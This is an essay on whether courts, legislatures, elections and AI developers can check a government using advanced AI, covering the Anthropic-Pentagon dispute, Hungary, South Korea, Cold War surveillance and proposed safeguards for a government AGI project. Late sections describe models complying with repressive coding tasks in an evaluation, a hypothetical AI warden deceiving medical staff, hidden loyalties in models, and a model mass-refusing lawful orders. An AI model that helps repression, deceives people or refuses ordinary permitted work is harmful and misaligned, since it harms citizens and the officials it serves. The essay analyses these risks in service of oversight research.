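Anthropic's refusal protected less than it may seem to. The two limits on military use were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. It also could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have known if officials had broken those terms.

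A check inside the Pentagon failed. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the assessment himself. An official with no stake in the negotiations might have noticed that Anthropic could not switch off an installed model, and the government might not have had to defend a claim it later abandoned.

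Lin's court was the most effective check, but the 27 days before it ruled were long enough to do damage. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A large company can survive a month of this, but a start-up that depended on government contracts might have given in before any judge ruled.

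The timing of the Washington case favoured the Pentagon, because even a victory for Anthropic would have come after the deadline for removing its products. In early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove them within 180 days. That period ended around 1 September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government "only had to win once". A government with several legal tools can try them all, and a company has to defeat each one, usually in a separate case. The June order on Anthropic's newest models relied on export controls. Anthropic's victory in March did not protect the company from such an order, though nothing public shows that officials issued the order because of the lawsuits.

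The government obeyed Lin's March order. It appealed without asking for an emergency suspension, and Anthropic kept its federal contracts. This is encouraging, but the government gave up little by obeying. The Pentagon kept its own ban, and the government could still work with Anthropic when it wanted to. In April the company discussed Mythos with the White House, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had started using it. A president who would lose power by obeying a court would face a much harder choice, and we cannot infer from this case what such a president would do.

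Anthropic also had unusually good evidence, because the president and the defence secretary announced the punishment and its motives on social media. A more careful official could have let the contract expire and quietly chosen another supplier. That would probably have been legal, because Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers. She also rejected Anthropic's argument, based on the steel seizure case, that the president had no power to order the ban. Her ruling protects a company against punishment for its speech and against unfair procedures, but the government can still stop buying from a company because it dislikes the company's limits.

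If the government had owned Anthropic, there would probably have been no lawsuit, because an agency cannot normally sue the president to keep its own rules. Amodei could only have objected inside the government or resigned. But this advantage of private ownership depends on companies being willing to refuse government demands.

### Rival suppliers

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. It said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a message to his staff. On 3 March Altman told OpenAI employees that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript quoted on Techdirt's *anthropic* page.

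Google signed a Pentagon contract too, although 600 employees had signed a letter asking it not to give in. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* reports Andreas Kirsch's view that the wording was loose enough to let the Pentagon do whatever it wanted. Kirsch supports a union campaign at Google DeepMind, so he is not a neutral observer. The Pentagon may also never use the models for either purpose that Anthropic refused, and Lin's order does not describe any plan to use Claude for them.

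But these contracts greatly weakened Anthropic's refusal as a check on the government. Hegseth had told Amodei, correctly, that he had other suppliers. Having several developers made it safer for one of them to refuse, since the government could not claim that it had nowhere else to go, but it also meant that one refusal deprived the government of little. The Pentagon would have lost access to a capability only if all the leading developers had refused, and an agreement among competitors to do that could break antitrust law.

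Employees might have done more, because every developer needs skilled researchers. Staff from OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court as individuals, against the interests of their employers' new customer. But thezvi writes of the Google dispute that employees would have mattered only if they had been willing to strike or quit, and this time they did neither.

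## How have checks and balances held up in the past?

Checks and balances have worked better against leaders who try to seize power suddenly than against leaders who weaken those checks one law at a time. They have worked poorly for overseeing secret government technology. Congress usually found out about it late, and sometimes only after somebody had broken the law to expose it. In the Anthropic case the government obeyed a court, but it had little to lose by doing so, much less than leaders elsewhere have had.

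### How far have the checks weakened?

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts on each country, typically five or more per question, to rate hundreds of features of its political system. Its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the quality of elections with limits on the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law.

V-Dem gave the United States a score of 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. Of V-Dem's more than 25,000 yearly scores, which go back to 1789, only 36 fell further from the year before. The largest fall was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States dropped from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries. A comparable decline took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in Turkey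 under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

Weaker checks on the president account for much of the fall. V-Dem's score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in over a century, while judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The experts' rating of how likely Congress was to investigate illegal conduct by the executive fell from 3.7 out of 4 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. Their rating for other watchdogs, such as auditors and prosecutors, fell from 3.2 to 1.4. Congress passed 49 laws in 2025, almost all on minor matters, while President Trump signed 225 executive orders.

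Election scores barely moved, but V-Dem reassesses elections only in years when a country holds them, so the 2025 scores describe the 2024 vote.

All these numbers are judgements, and the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that the experts making them may have become gloomier about democracy in general. They looked at facts that need less interpretation, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. One reply is that such facts miss part of what V-Dem tries to measure, because a leader can weaken the courts and the press for years and still lose an election, as Orbán eventually did.

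Other indices also recorded a smaller American decline. Pew Research Center compared V-Dem's figures with those of Freedom House, an American non-profit, and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company.

| Index | Scale | 2024 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 24% |
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 84 | 81 | 4% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 0 to 10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 3% |

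The three agree on the direction but differ widely on the size, partly because V-Dem's index gives more weight to limits on the executive. V-Dem puts the American score for 2025 between 0.51 and 0.62. That range reflects disagreement among the experts, so it would not account for a bias they all shared.

The legislative constraints score may have fallen because Republicans in Congress did not want to confront a Republican president in 2025. If so, it should recover after Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. If it stays low, Congress itself has probably lost power.

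### A sudden attempt and a gradual one

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. The constitution lets a majority of the Assembly demand an end to martial law, so Yoon needed to keep its members out of the chamber. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, soldiers arrived by helicopter and some broke windows to get in. Yoon told commanders to "break down the door and pull out those inside". The police chief ordered a complete blockade, and some legislators climbed over fences to reach the building.

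They held the vote within two and a half hours of the declaration, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, and Yoon gave way before morning. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection and his defence minister to 30 years. Yoon has appealed, and the ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*.

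The Constitutional Court said that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police were passive in carrying out their orders. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* describes most of the soldiers and police as half-hearted and some as actively resisting. It also notes that in 1952 the Assembly passed a similar resolution, which the president ignored. The Assembly used much the same legal power both times, and whether it worked depended on how soldiers, officials and citizens responded.

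Yoon also planned badly. The criminal court did not consider his plan very sophisticated, and noted efforts to limit the use of live ammunition. Someone better prepared might have cut the power or arrested the Speaker first. Michigan Public (2025) reported that South Korea's parliament has since tightened the requirements for declaring martial law. A stricter law would still work only if soldiers were willing to follow it.

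A soldier who thinks an order is wrong can walk slowly, pretend to misunderstand it or wait for someone else to go first, but obedient robots would have followed the order to clear the chamber.

Viktor Orbán gained the power to change Hungary's constitution through an election, without using soldiers. His party, Fidesz, won 53 per cent of the vote in 2010 but received 68 per cent of the seats, because the electoral law gave extra seats to the winner. Changing the constitution took only a single two-thirds vote of Hungary's one-chamber parliament, so Fidesz had enough seats to do it alone. In *Testimony*, given to an American government commission, Scheppele (2013) explained how Fidesz used this majority, with each step making the next one easier.

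Fidesz amended the constitution twelve times in its first year in government. One clause required a four-fifths vote before parliament could begin drafting a new constitution, but a two-thirds vote could repeal the clause itself, so Fidesz repealed it. It abolished the rule that a majority of the parties had to approve each nominee to the Constitutional Court, and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. Within three years it had chosen nine of the 15. Anyone in Hungary had been able to ask the court to review a law, but Fidesz restricted that right mostly to people whom a law had directly injured, and they could rarely challenge changes to the structure of government. When the court still struck down some of the party's laws, Fidesz wrote them into the constitution, where the court could no longer review their content.

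Nobody had an obviously illegal order to refuse. Scheppele, a strong critic of the government who had worked at the Hungarian court, accepted that the changes were formally legal. She also pointed out that they filled thousands of pages and that even Hungarian lawyers could not keep up. In *Hungary's Illiberal Turn*, Bánkuti described how Fidesz also gave its supporters long terms in important posts from which they could obstruct future governments.

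Voters removed Orbán on 12 April 2026, after sixteen years in power. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats, according to the European Center for Populism Studies' *Explaining Hungary’s Paradox*, so it too could change the constitution without other parties' votes. In July parliament voted by 139 to 6 to end the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Orbán had chosen, and to restore a retirement age that removed the head of the Constitutional Court. Fidesz boycotted the vote. Sulyok had earlier asked the court for a ruling, but seven judges withdrew because the case concerned them personally, which left too few to hear it, according to Adevărul's *Parlamentul ungar votează demiterea președintelui numit în timpul guvernării Viktor Orbán*.

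Sulyok signed the amendment. It also restores the Constitutional Court's power to review budget laws, according to Lidovky.cz's *Maďarský prezident podepsal svůj konec ve funkci* (2026). It bars people from sitting in parliament for more than 12 years, which will keep several leading Fidesz members from standing again. Magyar has left the central bank's governor in place, although Orbán appointed him too (The Irish Times' *Hungary’s new prime minister to remove president and other ‘Orbán puppets’* (2026)). In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, Jaraczewski (2026) considers the dismissals dangerous but necessary. Hungarians have to trust Magyar to restrain himself, because nobody can limit the majority he is using to rebuild checks on power.

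Elections have often worked as a check after others had failed. Nord and colleagues list five countries that reversed a decline before democracy broke down: Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland. In all but Lesotho, the turning point was an election that the ruling party lost. Recovery is slow, though. Poland changed government in 2023, but its democracy score in 2025 was still below its 2015 level.

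Hungary offers some reassurance about AGI, because Orbán controlled parliament, most of the media and the courts, and still lost. But he had to leave office because he had no way to govern a country whose officials, police and taxpayers knew he had been defeated. A leader whose AI could do most of those people's work might be able to stay in power after losing.

### Does law restrain leaders, or only politics?

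The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that Madison's system no longer restrains presidents. They wrote that in crises such as the terrorist attacks of 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008, Congress and the courts know too little and act too slowly, so Congress hands over broad powers and judges defer. In their view, politics still restrains presidents, who need votes and cooperation and lose both if people suspect their motives. Presidents therefore often choose to limit their own power, for instance by appointing members of the other party. Posner and Vermeule thought these political limits were strong enough that fears of an American dictatorship were exaggerated.

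Another law professor, Richard Pildes, replied in a 2012 review that they had separated law from politics too sharply. He argued that even a president who cared only about results would have good reason to obey the law, because officials, allies and voters treat lawful conduct as evidence that a leader can be trusted.

The South Korean case supports Pildes's argument more than it first appears to. The Assembly's resolution could not physically stop soldiers, and in 1952 it stopped nobody. But in 2024 every soldier, official and citizen learned from it at the same moment which side was legally in the right. Davidson's account of coups helps explain why this mattered. On that account, soldiers back whoever they expect other soldiers to back, and a public vote changes those expectations.

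The American evidence is mixed. Posner and Vermeule would predict Congress's weakness in 2025. They would have more trouble explaining why courts lost so little of their score, or why presidents gave back the steel mills and stopped collecting the emergency tariffs when the Supreme Court told them to. However, Trump replaced those tariffs with a 10 per cent global tariff under another law, a move Nord and colleagues regard as a way round the ruling.

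Posner and Vermeule argue that the executive is restrained mainly by its need for willing officials and a cooperative public. If they are right, AGI should worry people more, because it could remove that need.

### Presidents, prime ministers and the Communist Party

A president with a fixed term can face a hostile legislature for years, with neither able to remove the other by ordinary means. The political scientist Juan Linz thought this made presidential systems prone to breakdown, because both sides can claim that voters chose them. Yoon made such a claim and complained of 22 impeachment motions against his officials and cuts to his budget. His judges did not accept this as an excuse, but the criminal court thought South Korea lacked ways to calm such conflicts early. In the United States, removing a president takes a two-thirds vote of the Senate, which has never convicted one.

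Prime ministers are much easier to remove. Boris Johnson announced his resignation in July 2022 after dozens of British ministers quit within days, and his successor, Liz Truss, lasted 49 days in office. British courts can also act fast. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Johnson had suspended Parliament unlawfully, and members returned to work the next day.

But British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. In 2023 the Supreme Court found that Rwanda was not a safe place to send asylum seekers, and the following year Parliament passed an act requiring judges to treat it as safe. A British government could weaken the courts with an ordinary majority in the House of Commons, rather than the two-thirds majority Orbán had, though it would have to wait about a year if the House of Lords objected. Nord and colleagues added the United Kingdom to their list of declining democracies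 in 2025.

Scheppele thought Hungary had been unusually exposed because its checks on the majority all depended on one court. The United States also has a second legislative chamber, a separately elected president and state governments with their own courts, so a majority would have to take over several institutions to gain the same control. These institutions make an American AGI project harder to authorise by law than a British one, and they make a president who misused it much harder to remove than a prime minister.

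China's main limits on its leader were rules within the Communist Party. After Mao Zedong's death, senior officials tried to prevent another one-man dictatorship by sharing power and limiting the presidency to two terms. The legislature abolished the term limit in 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2, and Xi Jinping has since begun a third term. The Party's discipline inspectors punish many officials but answer to its leadership. The armed forces also belong to the Party. If Xi took direct control of Chinese AGI, an opponent would have to persuade or defeat him inside the Party, without the help of independent courts, free elections or a free press.

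### Six surveillance and policing systems

Do these differences matter once governments use AI? Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, one from each of six countries:

- Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras, which operate in more than 6,000 American cities
- facial recognition vans used by 13 British police forces
- SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud
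- Lavender, which recommended targets to the Israeli army in Gaza
- a policing platform that monitors Uyghurs in the Chinese region of Xinjiang
- Sfera, a facial recognition system in the Moscow metro

They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its present use, and looked for features that helped with authoritarian practices such as weakening accountability or punishing people in advance. They relied on public sources, including leaked screenshots and technical audits. They had expected democracies and autocracies to differ clearly.

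Instead, they found similar features in both. Governments linked databases collected for other purposes, exempted police from the rules, and relied on human review that was only a formality. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares, but by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. American police must record why they search Flock's data, but many enter reasons too vague for anyone to audit the searches. Some federal agencies get the data informally from local officers, which lets them avoid state laws.

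None of this required advanced AI. In Xinjiang, sophisticated cameras gather the information, but simple rules decide whom the police detain.

Sania and colleagues also found that dividing control can weaken accountability. Israel, Russia and China ran their systems centrally, with few people able to object. Flock's network belongs to no single authority, so the company, its customers and the police can each blame someone else when officers misuse it. This complicates the case for having several AI developers rather than one. More organisations help only if each has a clear duty and someone can see whether it fulfils that duty.

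However, the study does not show that the political system makes little difference, because it covers six very dissimilar cases and was designed to identify features that enable abuse, leaving those that restrain it for later work. Its own evidence points to one large difference. Amsterdam shut down SlimmeCheck after finding that it was more likely to flag foreigners wrongly and performed worse than the process it was meant to replace. SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled. Xinjiang's platform, which has helped the police detain people on a mass scale, is still expanding.

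### The bomb

People who expect a government AGI project often compare it with the Manhattan Project, which had almost no oversight. Congress paid about $2 billion for the atomic bomb, and nearly all its members voted for the money without knowing what it was for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into wasteful war spending, began asking about one of the project's plants. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. In 1944, officials who needed more money told a few congressional leaders about the bomb. Truman got a full briefing only in April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president.

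The project employed more than 100,000 people but kept this secret because very few of them knew what they were making. An AGI project could not hide its existence so well, because the public already knows the companies, the products and the locations of many data centres. But it could hide how officials use the result. Everyone learned about the bomb when the United States dropped it on Hiroshima, whereas a government could use AGI for years to monitor opponents or plan prosecutions without any visible event.

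After the war Congress tried to recover control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took the weapons programme from the army and gave it to a civilian commission. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee had expert staff, access to secrets and the power to send bills to both chambers. Few congressional committees have had so much authority over an agency.

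Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy used much of its authority to demand more weapons. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed with them. The committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to go ahead, and in January 1950 Truman did. Most of the debate took place in secret, and the public had little part in it. The committee later promoted civilian nuclear power as well. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

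Civilian custody did not last either. At first the commission held the bombs, and the armed forces could get them only on the president's order. Military leaders argued that this would cause too much delay in a war, and by the late 1960s the armed forces held almost the whole stockpile.

A similar committee for AGI would have the same weakness, because legislators who want a seat on it will tend to believe in the project. Civilian custody would be harder to arrange, because an agency could count bombs and lock them up but could not tell whether an army had kept copies of model weights. However, the committee could use AGI to help with its oversight, which was not possible with nuclear weapons.

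Sole presidential authority over nuclear weapons shows how a check on one group can leave another unchecked. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his permission, partly to keep the decision away from generals. Once the Soviet Union had long-range missiles, a president might have only minutes to respond to an attack, so the procedure came to favour speed. Today the president can order a launch without the consent of Congress, the defence secretary or anyone else. Officers confirm that the order comes from the president, but they have no authority to block it because they think it unwise.

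Military officers may refuse an illegal order, as Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017. When a senator asked what would happen after a refusal, Kehler said he did not know exactly. An earlier case suggests how the armed forces prepare for such refusals. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

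Speed is a much weaker reason for giving a president sole authority over AGI than over nuclear weapons, though the nuclear arrangement would be easy to copy because officials already talk about a race in which hours matter. A missile crosses the world in about half an hour, while most of what a government would do with AGI, from research to law enforcement, can wait for a second official's approval. The danger is also different, because a president would have reasons to use AGI at home every day. Nuclear weapons are nearly useless for ruling one's own country, and no president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so Americans have lived with sole authority without finding out what it would do to their democracy.

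### Thirty years of secret surveillance

The clearest precedent for misuse at home is American surveillance during the Cold War. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and found abuses under every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon. The FBI had tried to break up lawful political groups, and had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. The CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters. For three decades, the three main telegraph companies had given the National Security Agency and its predecessors copies of international telegrams without warrants.

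The official checks did not discover most of this. In 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed them to newspapers. In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed that the CIA had spied on Americans, and the Senate set up Church's committee the following month. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, a secret court to approve surveillance of foreign agents inside the United States.

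The reforms ended some of the worst practices, but the new overseers could become used to what they saw. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The secret court had repeatedly approved the programme, and the intelligence committees knew of it. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court, hearing the case in public, ruled that the law had never authorised it. Congress ended the bulk collection that year.

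Even while these programmes stayed secret, people had some protection because analysts could read only so much. AGI would remove that limit. At the peak of the telegram programme, analysts chose about 150,000 messages a month to read. An AI could read every telegram and email, and connect what it found to tax and travel records. Such a programme would also need far fewer staff who might reveal it to a reporter.

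### When checks fail together

Having many checks can make a country safer, because a leader would have to defeat all of them, but how much safer depends on whether they fail for separate reasons. Suppose a hypothetical country has five checks on its leader: the legislature, the courts, the inspectors general, the press and the private developers of AI. If each check fails 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent, about one attempt in 400.

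If there is also a 10 per cent chance of a single event that disables all five checks, the chance of total failure becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0024, or about 10.2 per cent. That is more than forty times the earlier figure, even though each check is as strong as before when the event does not happen. Adding a sixth check of the same kind would reduce the total only to about 10.1 per cent, while halving the chance of the shared event would reduce it to 5.2 per cent.

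Secrecy disabled several checks on the Manhattan Project at once, because courts, reporters and almost all of Congress could not act on something they had never heard of. In Hungary, one party's two-thirds majority let it rewrite the rules for every other institution. South Korea's President Yoon had no comparable advantage when he declared martial law in 2024. He commanded the army, but his opponents controlled the Assembly, he could not dismiss the constitutional judges, and television showed the whole country what his soldiers were doing.

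AI could create new ways for several checks to fail together. If the legislature, the courts and the inspectors general all relied on a model from one government project, a hidden loyalty in that model could mislead all of them. Nationalisation would also put the developers under the president, who can already dismiss the inspectors general, so one person could silence both groups.

Separate owners do not guarantee independence, however. The three telegraph companies were private, and any of them could have refused to hand over customers' messages. Officials told them that national security required their cooperation, and all three handed over messages for thirty years.

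## Can limits be built into a government project and into the AI it uses?

Congress could write limits into the law that sets up a government project, and developers could train the project's AI to refuse certain orders. Both would work only while people outside the project could check that the limits were still in place and act if they were not. The telegraph companies handed over their customers' messages for thirty years partly because almost no outsider knew about it.

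### Rules for the project

A government AGI project would probably begin in a crisis, when officials tend to use whatever plan already exists. Forethought therefore wants somebody to write a plan now, one that spreads power among several people and institutions. Most of the safeguards Forethought suggests have precedents in American government.

| Safeguard | Abuse it would hinder | Who could remove or defeat it |
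|---|---|---|
| A board with members from several parties or institutions | One official deciding alone what to train | The president, by dismissing members, or Congress, by changing the law |
| Approval by more than one person for dangerous uses | A commander or director secretly turning AI on opponents | Whoever appoints the approvers |
| An expiry date | Emergency powers that outlast the emergency | Congress, by renewing them |
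| Outside audits | Hidden loyalties and false safety reports | The project's leaders, by denying access |
| Several suppliers | One company planting the same bias in every system | Procurement officials, or companies that merge |
| Logs of AI use | Unlawful acts that leave no witness | Whoever runs the computers, or a president who keeps the logs secret |
| Protected disclosure to Congress | Wrongdoing that staff know about but dare not report | Congress, or officials who punish staff anyway |

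Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives the most detailed design for a board in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, but takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. An act of Congress would let a board of technical experts forbid the project to train a larger model or to use a finished one in its own research. Engineers would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable) before training, after the main phase of training, before the project used the model internally, and before the model got access to more data or computers. Each step would need approval from a supermajority of the board.

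Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing members the same way as those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. If a supermajority means four votes out of five, the president's party would need at least one vote from outside the party to approve a risky step.

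Stopping would be much easier. Any technician who feared imminent danger could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would stay away from the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. A saboteur could abuse this arrangement, but a halt of more than about an hour would need a senior person's consent, and longer halts would need approval from more senior staff and eventually from the board. The president could also order a halt alone.

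However, the board would judge only whether a model was technically safe, and would have no say in how the government used it. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the scope of the design. A model that reliably did what the president wanted could pass every safety case and then be used against the president's opponents.

The president could probably also dismiss the board's members under *Trump v. Slaughter*, because a veto over a government project is almost certainly an executive power. Letting congressional leaders appoint some members would not solve this. The Court held in 1976 that election commissioners appointed this way could not enforce the law, because enforcement is an executive task. Congress can therefore protect the board from dismissal only by limiting it to inspecting and reporting, with no power to give orders.

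Inspection can still be useful. The Energy Department may reject the nuclear safety board's recommendations, but it must respond to them and let the board into its plants. Forethought wants the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, to be better able to audit military and intelligence AI. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the GAO has enough technical expertise and suggests a special inspector general, like the one who oversaw reconstruction spending in Afghanistan. The GAO's advantage is that its head does not answer to the president.

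For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests requiring several people's approval, limiting how much force one person can command, and using software that confines the weapons to a set area. Requiring several approvers protects little if the same leader chose them all. A search warrant is a better model, since police need permission from a judge who does not work for them. Congress could require a similar order before officials used AI to search an American's combined tax, travel and message records. Requiring outsiders to approve military orders would be harder, because the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. A limit on the force that any officer below the president could command would be easier to defend in court, but it would not restrain the president.

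If a power had an expiry date, the president would have to persuade Congress to renew it, and Congress could take it back without overcoming a veto. But legislators often agree to renewals. Congress repeatedly extended expiring parts of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after the attacks of 2001, before letting them lapse in 2020. The model weights would still exist after the law expired, so the law would have to specify who then took custody of them and of the computers.

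Buying from several suppliers is hard to combine with a centralised project, which by definition has no domestic rival at the frontier. The government could still buy somewhat weaker models from private companies and use them to check the project's work. It could also avoid depending on one company for everything from chips to software.

Outsiders also need a way to find out what officials have done with the AI. Government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, so there may be no record unless officials keep logs. Forethought proposes requiring logs of all government use of AI, protecting those logs by law as federal records, and using software to report suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. In principle, AI is easier to audit than officials are, because current models write out much of their reasoning and other AI systems can check it.

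Staff may notice problems that don't appear in the logs. Hastings-Woodhouse favours a procedure like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel, ideally with nobody from the objector's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. A representative could speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous. Federal law already protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger is hard to prove when an AI system has not yet caused harm. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Forethought also wants people in secret programmes to be free to talk to Congress. These protections will help less as AI replaces the staff, which is a good reason to add automatic alerts.

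Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends a plan for responding to a coup inside the project, which might involve an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Such a plan could stop a rogue director, but it would probably fail against a president, who would command the soldiers.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building limits into the AI itself. They want AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers on their own, to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their boss loyally and break the law whenever the boss would gain from it and would probably get away with it.

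The risk of lawsuits would give a henchman in a private company some reason to obey the law. Government officials have less to fear, because they often have legal immunity, their employers usually pay any damages, and a president can pardon crimes. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, and few disputed that lawsuits would deter government AI less than they deter human officials, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

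O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who needs daily medicine to avoid losing some of his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden punishes him by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI, the prisoner cannot sue it, because it is not a legal person. A suit against the medical staff would fail because the AI deceived them. In some states he cannot sue the state either, which leaves him nobody to hold responsible for the same injury.

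One proposal for making AI obey the law does not cover every law. It gives priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to the basic rules on compensation for harm, and it would let an AI take some legal risks. It would also require an AI to pass a test of whether it obeys the law before doing sensitive government work.

The choice of laws matters because even an accurate AI can refuse many more lawful orders than unlawful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that government AI receives a million orders a day, of which 100 are unlawful, and correctly judges 99 per cent of each kind. It would refuse 99 unlawful orders but also 9,999 lawful ones, so only about one refusal in a hundred would be justified. Officials would soon have a good argument for overriding refusals. An AI that refused only in the gravest cases, and referred other doubtful orders to a human lawyer, would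 be easier to defend.

The AI must also decide what the law means. If it relied on its own reading, it might reach conclusions that no court would accept and act on them everywhere at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the AI to predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribed judges, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon. But many questions about what the executive may do never reach a court.

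The executive's own lawyers usually answer those questions. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues interpretations that bind the rest of the executive branch. In August 2002 it advised the CIA that waterboarding a prisoner would not break the federal law against torture. Jack Goldsmith, who later ran the office, withdrew the main opinion behind that advice in 2004. An AI that deferred to the office would have helped with the waterboarding in the meantime, while one that refused would have overruled the officials whose job is to interpret the law for the president. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require such refusals.

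They also cite a suggestion from *AI 2027* that, in a constitutional crisis, military AI could stand aside and leave the matter to human soldiers. This assumes there are enough soldiers left. Standing aside could also help a plotter, since Davidson thinks a coup might succeed with a tenth of the military's machines if the rest did nothing.

Giving judges the final word creates a different danger, because a single trial judge might change the behaviour of every government AI in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country should hear such cases first.

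Even an AI that followed the law perfectly would not stop a leader who used legal means. It would have helped Fidesz draft its amendments to Hungary's constitution, because the changes were formally legal. It could also help a government enforce every minor rule, as Rozenshtein feared. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale, so legislators may need to pass new laws before obeying the law is enough.

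### What developers tell their models

Anthropic trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider how somebody is gaining power, whether elections, courts and the press can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly.

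OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, lists particular uses that its models should never assist, which in 2025 included persecution and mass surveillance. A list like this is easier to test than Anthropic's broader wording, which depends more on the model's judgement but could cover methods of seizing power that nobody has thought of yet.

Anthropic's constitution applies to the Claude models that it offers to the general public, so the company could train a special government model under different rules. Zvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document also does not say who may change the rules or who must approve a change. An article in Lawfare questions where a company gets the authority to write a constitution. Law-following AI is less open to that objection, since elected legislators write the laws and courts settle disputes about them.

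### What tests have found

The political scientist Andrew Hall tested five leading models in March 2026. *The Dictatorship Eval* describes his 138 scenarios, which are based on the methods of authoritarian rulers, such as mass surveillance, disinformation and attacks on judges. Hall wrote requests at six levels of difficulty, from blunt requests to harmless-looking coding tasks inside software with an obviously repressive purpose. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, and Hall counted a score of 4 or more as resistance.

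Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every blunt request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. But all five models complied with almost all the coding tasks. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database that gave citizens social credit scores, without questioning its purpose. In one of the rare refusals, Opus 4.6 would not improve code for finding and disrupting dissidents.

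This is a serious weakness, because a government would probably divide an abusive programme into many small technical jobs anyway. People have the same weakness. Most workers on the Manhattan Project, for example, did not know what they were making.

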